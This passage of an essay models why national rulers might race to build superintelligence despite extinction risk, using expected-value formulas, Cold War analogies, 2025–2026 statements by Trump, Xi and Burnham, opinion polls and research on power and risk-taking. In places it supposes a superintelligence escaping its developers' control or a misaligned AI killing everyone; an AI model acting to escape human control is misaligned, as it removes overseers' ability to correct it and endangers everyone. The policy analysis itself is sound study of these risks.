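which means that *s* can be no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses exactly that level, or full safety if its lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

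| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

A ruler who values defeat at 0 has an enmity of 1. The citizen, who values defeat at 8 and success at 11, has an enmity of 1 − 8/11, or about 0.27. Two such rulers racing each other would run an 80 percent risk of disaster, compared with 27 percent for two governments that shared their citizens' values. Enmity in this sense doesn't require hatred, since a ruler who only dreaded a trial would behave the same way.

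Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Monitoring could still help, because their model assumes every team is racing, whereas inspectors could reassure each side that the other had stopped.

### "Better dead than Red"

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare the AI race to the Cold War, when the slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to communism would be worse than risking nuclear war. They warn that officials who reason the same way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. If several powers did so, the combined risk would be higher. For example, two independent projects that each had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would together have a 36 percent chance.

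Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the caution of Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project. When scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote his reasoning that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Compton was thinking about humanity as a whole, and he was not a head of state. A Nazi victory might have been far more dangerous to President Franklin Roosevelt than to him.

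The slogan itself is not good evidence of a gap between rulers and citizens, because many ordinary anticommunists agreed with it. They may have expected communist rule to be terrible for them too, or thought some principles worth dying for. They may also have doubted that standing up to the Soviet Union would lead to war.

Katzke and Futerman show how the same reasoning could apply to AI. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of extinction. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that considers domination as bad as extinction will build superintelligence, because building it carries the lower risk.

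The answer changes if defeat is better than death. Suppose success would only preserve the present, which is worth 10. Building is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to everyone. Holding back is worth only 8 to a ruler who values defeat at 0, so he builds. To a citizen who values defeat at 8, and who expects China to keep control of its AI, holding back is worth 9.6. The usual assumption in international relations that a state cares most about its own survival can therefore hide a disagreement between its ruler and its citizens, who can outlive the state, as East Germany's did.

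### Would racing really save the ruler?

Katzke and Futerman think racing would be so dangerous that each side would do best by copying the other, as in Grace's model with even odds of extinction. They call this a trust dilemma, and they do not conclude that the United States should race. They argue that inspections would not have to be perfect, because both sides would gain so much from restraint.

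A ruler who fears defeat needs more reassurance than his citizens do. If racing carried a 50 percent risk of extinction, it would be worth 7.5 to the ambitious ruler, and he would hold back only if he were at least 75 percent sure that doing so would not lead to defeat. The citizen, to whom racing would be worth 5.5, would prefer to hold back even if defeat were certain. If the risk were below 33 percent, reassurance would not be enough for the ruler, because he would race even without a rival for the sake of what he could gain. Katzke and Futerman exclude such rulers by assuming that states want security rather than expansion.

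They also dispute the assumption that racing removes the risk of defeat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, likewise points out that at most one side can win, and that it might not be the United States. A race could also start a war, for example over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips.

A ruler whose country won the race to superintelligence might still lose power, and not only to the heads of an AI company. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence, such as the head of the project or part of the security services, would have the same decisive advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. They are mainly worried about American democracy, but a dictator would also have to worry about his generals and engineers.

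The formula can include both dangers. Let *f* be the chance that a rival or a coup defeats the ruler even if the race does not kill everyone. Racing is then worth (1 − *x*) · [(1 − *f*) · *u*₁ + *f* · *d*]. If holding back still brings defeat half the time, and a coup is as bad for each person as a foreign victory, the break-even risks become:

| Chance of defeat despite racing (*f*) | Ruler | Citizen |
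|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 18% |
| 25% | 56% | 12% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% |
| 67% | 0% | 0% |

These arguments can greatly reduce a ruler's reason to gamble. The ruler with the most to fear from defeat accepts no more danger than he would without a rival if racing is no better than holding back at keeping him in power. If racing is much worse at keeping him in power, he won't race at all.

How far they persuade him depends on whether he thinks they apply to him. A leader who believes his country is ahead and the AI will obey him personally may put *f* close to zero. He would see the concentration of power that threatens democracy as part of what he stood to gain. A president who expected a company or an intelligence agency to control the AI would have more to worry about.

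A ruler also has some control over the danger of being defeated if he holds back. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke it into doing so. An American president who raced to avoid defeat might then create the rival he feared. They suggest sharing research on how to keep AI under control, because no state gains if a rival loses control of its system. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

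Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on threats instead. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that comes close to dominance, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centers. A ruler who could stop a rival this way would not have to race to avoid defeat. If his chance of defeat after holding back fell from 50 to 10 percent, his break-even risk would fall from 67 to 40 percent, assuming that his own race would still succeed unless it killed everyone. But his rival could sabotage his project too, which would make racing even less attractive. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and bombing a nuclear power could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

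None of this would restrain a ruler who was about to lose power anyway. If holding back made defeat certain, and he valued defeat at 0, the same as extinction, he would race at any risk of extinction below 100 percent, even with only a small chance of winning. Most rulers in that position lead weak states that could not build a superintelligence. American presidents usually retire in comfort, although prosecutors brought four criminal cases against Donald Trump after his first term. A Chinese leader may have more to fear from his own colleagues. The Communist Party removed Zhao Ziyang as general secretary in 1989 for opposing the crackdown on the Tiananmen protests, and he spent his remaining 15 years under house arrest.

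## What rulers believe about their own danger

A ruler's exposure to a disaster affects his choices only if he believes the disaster might happen. Yudkowsky and Soares concede on the If Anyone Builds It website that a state might be reckless enough to build superintelligence if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. But they argue that these odds are far too optimistic, because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence.

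A ruler would not have to be unusually reckless to accept 95-to-5 odds. By the break-even formula, anyone whose life would improve by more than about 5 percent should take the gamble. The citizen in the earlier example would accept a risk of up to 9 percent. So if everyone believed these odds, rulers and citizens might agree to go ahead, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, their shared mistake about the odds would kill them all.

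When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, their median estimate was a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

### How a mistaken belief opens the gap

Suppose a ruler has exactly the citizen's values, 10 now and 11 after success, and therefore the same break-even risk of 9 percent. The true risk of extinction is 20 percent, but his advisers have convinced him that it is 2 percent. He expects the project to be worth 0.98 × 11 = 10.8, which is more than 10, so he goes ahead. Its true expected value is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8. Citizens who knew the true risk would refuse, although they have as much to lose from extinction and as much to gain from success as the ruler does.

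Any estimate below 9 percent leads him to the same decision, so a smaller error would be enough. Correcting his estimate would stop him, but not the ambitious ruler, who would accept a risk of up to 33 percent and would go ahead even if he knew the risk was 20 percent.

Citizens can also be mistaken. If the true risk were 2 percent and they believed it was 20, a well-informed ruler could go ahead against their wishes and still do what was best for them by their own values. We therefore can't tell from a disagreement about the danger who is right.

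A ruler can have reason to stop even if he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are probably wrong. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they are right and superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, and a 90 percent chance that it would be perfectly safe. He then faces a 10 percent risk of extinction, which is already above his limit. To go ahead, he has to be more than 90 percent sure that they are wrong.

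The problem gets worse when several rulers could each start a project. If five of them each had an independent 10 percent chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to go ahead, the chance that at least one would do so is 41 percent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. This risk gives Yudkowsky and Soares a good reason to want a coalition that could deter a ruler who disagreed.

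### What rulers said in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, warned that AI could lead to human extinction in the fairly near future, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). Within days the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Donald Trump repeatedly rejected these warnings over the next two weeks.

On September 13, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Deccan Chronicle, *Trump Slams Artificial Intelligence Critics As 'Negative Forces'*, 2026). The next day he wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the United States had one. He added that his administration already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail"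 AI needs*, 2026). That afternoon he called fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax (quoted in Corky, *Trump Says He Is the Only Guardrail Needed for AI*, 2026).

Trump gave his reasons at more length in a September 21 post, reproduced in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). He wrote that the people now saying AI would kill everyone had said the same about global warming. He said AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and he would not stifle its growth. But he also wrote "We will be careful", and said the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would rein things in if they had to.

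The next day Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. He also rejected global control of the technology (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). His new term covers all AI, including systems far weaker than superintelligence in the usual sense. On September 29 he announced the White House accord with AI companies (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

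Trump's position in these statements seems to be that a determined president could stop anything dangerous in time, not that AI is harmless. Prosecutors can restrain a company that behaves badly, but they could do nothing about a superintelligence that had already escaped the company's control.

His vice president, JD Vance, had sounded less certain in 2025. In February he told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by hand-wringing about safety. In May he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027, the scenario in which a misaligned AI kills everyone. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if it had to, Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China would keep going and leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

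Chinese leaders have talked more about control. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver needs to trust the brakes before pressing the accelerator. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities and had to be safe, reliable and controllable. At the White House on September 24, 2026, he said China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described this as the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

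Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on one point, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But he also said that American companies had to keep their lead over China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A ruler could want such an agreement because he feared an accidental war, without worrying about extinction.

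When American company heads asked for a slowdown in September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fear-mongering", according to Scribner.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has gone further than Trump or Xi. On November 30, 2026, he told a committee of MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI. In the accompanying statement, Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He wants other countries to agree to four principles:

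- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham did not mention extinction. He told the committee that he did not want to alarm anybody or suggest that "all is doom", according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

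### Public words and private beliefs

A ruler may have reasons to sound more or less worried than he is.

| Ruler | Statement | If he means it | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Fears of AI destroying humanity are a hoax | He sees almost no danger to himself | He wants to protect investment and the American lead, or distrusts the people giving the warnings |
| Xi | AI must always be under human control | He fears AI that nobody can control | His party wants control of any powerful technology, and common rules might slow a rival that is ahead |
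| Burnham | Nations must agree that humans always keep control | He fears that AI is outpacing the ability to oversee it | Britain gains influence by hosting the talks, and a slowdown would cost it less than it would cost the United States |

Such statements can't always be taken at face value. In late 1954, Soviet leaders were probably much more afraid of nuclear war than their speeches suggested. That March the premier, Georgy Malenkov, had said publicly that a new world war would mean the end of world civilization. His colleagues objected, and the next month he said that it would destroy only capitalism. Yet Soviet nuclear scientists had just warned the leadership privately that about 100 large hydrogen bombs could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Nikita Khrushchev helped to remove Malenkov the following year, partly by attacking the March speech, but later took much the same view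 himself.

Some American officials may also be more worried than they sound. Nate Soares describes a dinner at which other guests raised the danger of terrorists using AI. An elected official replied that his fears were more urgent, because he thought self-improving AI might lead within three years to a superintelligence that wiped everyone out. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares says many of his conversations in Washington have gone encouragingly well. The officials who agree to dine with him are probably more worried than most, and some may just be polite.

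Trump's statements about the danger of AI have varied. As a candidate in February 2024, he told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", although his example was a fake video of him promoting a product. He may have changed his mind since then or been talking about a different danger.

A ruler's sacrifices are better evidence than his statements of whether he thinks AI endangers him. A ruler who saw no danger would be unlikely to halt a leading AI project, because he would be giving up a lot. He would give up much less by making a speech, forming a committee or promising to keep humans involved in military decisions. But racing to build AI would not prove that a ruler felt safe, since he might fear AI and fear losing the race even more.

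### Are citizens more worried than officials?

Polls show that many Americans worry about extinction from AI, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. In the same month Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked about 2,400 American adults which of five threats was most likely to cause human extinction. Four percent chose AI, and 42 percent chose nuclear war.

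The two results are compatible, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, as homeowners are about fire. So the 46 percent would not all refuse a gamble with a small risk of extinction.

In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults when companies should develop AI that surpasses humans. Sixty-four percent said not until it was proven safe and controllable, or never. Only 5 percent favored developing it as fast as possible with little regulation. The institute campaigns for such limits, and waiting for proof of safety is hard to disagree with when the question doesn't mention the possible downsides of waiting.

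Nobody has comparable figures for heads of government. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The officials expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, and most supported government oversight. Many said they did not know enough to make decisions about AI. The survey was mostly about these nearer problems, so we can't compare its results with YouGov's to conclude that officials fear extinction less than the public does.

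By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a campaign by the group ControlAI that described superintelligence as a threat to human survival and called for binding rules. The two houses of Parliament have well over 1,000 members, and the supporters chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample. All these figures also predate the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed many people's minds.

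### Does power make people feel safer?

A ruler's position, as well as his advisers, might lead him to underestimate a danger. Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky (2006) reported five studies suggesting that people who feel powerful see less risk in the world and take more risks. In one study, people who were asked to write about a time when they had power over someone became more optimistic about risks. In another, people led to feel powerful were more willing to have unprotected sex in an imagined encounter. The effect was weaker when powerful people also felt responsible for others.

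Nathanael Fast and colleagues (2009) tested whether power gives people a false sense of control. They asked 38 people to recall having power, lacking it, or something unrelated, and then offered them a prize for predicting the roll of a die. Each person could roll it or let someone else do so, which made no difference to the odds. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll, compared with 69 percent of those who had recalled something unrelated and 58 percent of those who had recalled lacking power. In two further experiments, people who felt powerful also thought they had more influence over events they could not control.

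A president has real power over AI companies, unlike a student rolling a die, so Trump's claim to be the only guardrail AI needs may not reflect the same illusion. He may also simply have been boasting.

The experiments are also too small to be strong evidence. In the three groups that Fast and colleagues compared, the percentages would have changed a great deal if a few people had chosen differently. Related research on power has not held up well in larger samples. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap had 42 people hold either expansive "power poses" or contracted ones, and reported that the expansive poses led to more risk-taking and to hormonal changes. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people, the expansive poses made people feel more powerful but did not affect their hormones or their willingness to take risks. This shows that people can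 feel more powerful without behaving more recklessly, though it does not refute the earlier findings about remembered power.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on whether power is secure, but no simple rule fits their results. Jon Maner and colleagues (2007) found that people who were keen on power became more cautious once they had it, particularly when they might lose it. Jennifer Jordan, Niro Sivanathan and Galinsky (2011) found nearly the opposite, that powerful people took more risks when their position was unstable.

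Heads of state also differ from students who have spent a few minutes recalling a time when they had power. They may have held power for decades, with intelligence agencies to correct them or subordinates who are afraid to do so. They have also won contests that most ambitious people lose, which could convince them that they are good at beating the odds. Still, politicians probably make ordinary mistakes too. Joshua Kertzer (2022) reviewed experiments on both political elites and the public and found that the two groups usually responded similarly, though most of those elites ranked well below president.

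If the die experiment holds up, many rulers who fear AI in a rival's hands might feel safe with the same AI in their own. A ruler could then believe the warnings in general and still underestimate the danger from his own project.

### Company heads who see the danger and continue

Some people who say they believe in the danger are building the technology anyway. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, a phrase that could include disasters short of extinction. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 percent, but that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one.

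Musk's reasoning is like that of the leader in the 95-to-5 example, but with worse odds. Someone whose life is worth 10 now would accept a 20 percent risk of extinction if success raised that value above 12.5. Musk gave another reason when he introduced a new model in July 2025, saying that even if AI turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

Others expect the danger to push people to cooperate. Sundar Pichai of Google told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2025 that the underlying risk was fairly high, but that he was optimistic because people were more likely to come together to prevent a catastrophe as the risk rose. This is the shared-exposure argument applied to all of humanity. It fails if each company and government waits for the others to become frightened enough to act.

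Tan found that company heads also point to their rivals' carelessness. If a company head thought a rival's project had a 25 percent chance of killing everyone and his own had a 20 percent chance, he could believe in the danger and still think that going first would save lives. He might be wrong about how much safer his company was, since every company head can reason the same way.

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies said they wanted to slow down. Amodei published an essay warning that humans could lose control of AI and calling for companies and governments to slow its progress. Altman and Musk said they shared his concerns. Altman also said he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside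 the company whatever its rivals did, but not that it would slow down alone.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told them to go ahead and to "stop pretending you need anyone else’s permission". He suggested they were partly worried about liability for a damaging cyberattack. His challenge was fair to a company head who thought his own work was making the world more dangerous, but less fair to one who thought his rivals would carry on if he stopped, since he would then give up his influence without making anyone much safer.

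The heads of AI companies are the best available evidence that believing in the danger does not by itself make people stop developing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that someone who puts the risk at 20 percent has not understood it. But a ruler who listened to experts would hear 20 percent more often than near-certainty, and 20 percent would not be enough to make an ambitious ruler stop.

### Gwern's parable

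In *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* (2014), the pseudonymous writer Gwern doubts that political elites would respond even to a danger they had seen for themselves. The parable is set in a future country called Nacirema, whose government develops a revolutionary technology and tries an early version abroad, destroying whole cities. Experts warn that a hostile power in the East will copy the technology, which they expect to take at least another decade, and that an arms race could end civilization. A famous scientist proposes threatening to destroy the rival unless it accepts inspections. Others suggest treaties, a UN agency or giving up the technology. The politicians do nothing that matters, the rival succeeds in half the expected time, and the arms race begins.

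Nacirema is "American" spelled backwards, and the story is about the atomic bomb, with the mathematician John von Neumann as the scientist and the Soviet Union as the rival. Gwern argues that the conditions for action were unusually good. The bomb had already destroyed two cities, eminent scientists had given warnings, and the government had several years to act. If the government failed then, he sees little reason to expect better with AI, where nobody could show politicians an extinction in advance.

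Readers objected that von Neumann's plan was terrible, so rejecting it was not a failure. The United States would have had to inspect every possible rival, including its allies, and be ready to destroy any that refused, for as long as nuclear weapons remained dangerous. One reader concluded that if inertia had kept politicians from doing this, that was an argument for inertia. Another said the ultimatum would probably have started a conventional war that devastated Europe.

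Gwern answered that surviving the Cold War does not prove it was the safer choice, just as winning a lottery does not prove that buying the ticket was wise. He also thought inspections would have been easier than his critics supposed, because making a bomb required large amounts of uranium ore and either enormous quantities of electricity or specialized equipment. He is right about the lottery, but by the same reasoning he cannot know that the ultimatum would have been safer. The United States had only about 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947, so it might have been unable to carry out its threat.

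The story also leaves out the politicians' attempt to control nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, after which it would give up its own bombs. The Soviet Union refused because it did not want to stop its program while the Americans still had theirs. President Harry Truman had written in his diary in July 1945 that the bomb was "the most terrible" in history. Leaders in both countries knew the weapon was dangerous, and their distrust of each other contributed more to the arms race than any doubt about the danger.

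One reader argued that Stalin cared mainly about himself, so a threat to kill him personally would have made him accept inspections, at least officially. Another replied that Saddam Hussein had faced a threat to his own rule and had not complied. Gwern thought Saddam had good reason to consider the threat a bluff, because he believed the Americans needed him as a counterweight to Iran. Stalin would have had no such reason, since the Americans regarded him as their main enemy.

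Saddam's case supports the idea that a ruler's belief about his danger matters more than his actual exposure to it. He let UN inspectors return in November 2002 but did not convince the United States that he had disarmed. He later told an American interrogator that he had expected no more than a few days of bombing, as in 1998. He was hanged in 2006. Although he was in extreme personal danger, his fear of death did not protect him because he had misjudged the threat.

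### What has changed leaders' minds

Some leaders have become more afraid after a single briefing. Khrushchev told the Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal that when he first learned all the facts about nuclear weapons, he could not sleep for several days. Then he decided from the same facts that nobody could ever use the weapons, and he could sleep again. That assumption nearly proved wrong in Cuba in 1962.

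Fiction may help too, as it seems to have done with Reagan. Bruce Reed, President Joe Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in 2023 that Biden had become more worried about AI after watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which an AI escapes human control. Biden had also seen fake images of himself and heard how AI could copy a voice. His staff had already been working on AI policy for months, so the film probably did more to deepen his concern than to change his actions.

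Burnham has explained unusually clearly what persuaded him. The most important source seems to have been the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. It told him in a letter that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. It also said that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, although this was highly uncertain. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter's signatories also said they knew of no method to ensure that a model always does what its developers intend.

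Burnham had also spoken to the heads of AI companies, some of whom told him that governments needed to intervene. He told the committee that the government's cybersecurity center received reports of more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that one recent attack had hit the department that pays benefits and pensions. A cyberattack is poor evidence about extinction, but it may make a ruler take the other warnings more seriously.

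Trump heard some of the same warnings and rejected them, perhaps partly because of who delivered them. Burnham called Amodei to ask what Anthropic was seeing in its research, while Trump accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". The Pentagon had earlier labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as Scribner notes, so Trump had reason to regard Amodei as an opponent.

Sacks admitted to the company heads, "I don't see what you see in the lab." A government that depends on companies for its information has to decide whether to trust them, since they may have reasons to exaggerate or hide a danger. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, complained that Anthropic had recently blacked out much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A ruler with his own testers has less need to guess the companies' motives.

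Rulers may not need to believe that extinction is likely before they act to prevent it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book though he was skeptical that AI would lead to extinction. In a comment quoted by Soares, he acknowledged that his skepticism might be a failure of imagination and said it was time to take prudent steps against the worst outcomes. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so his view may not be typical of former officials. But a ruler who had the citizen's values and saw at least a 10 percent chance that the warnings of certain death were right would have reason to agree with him.
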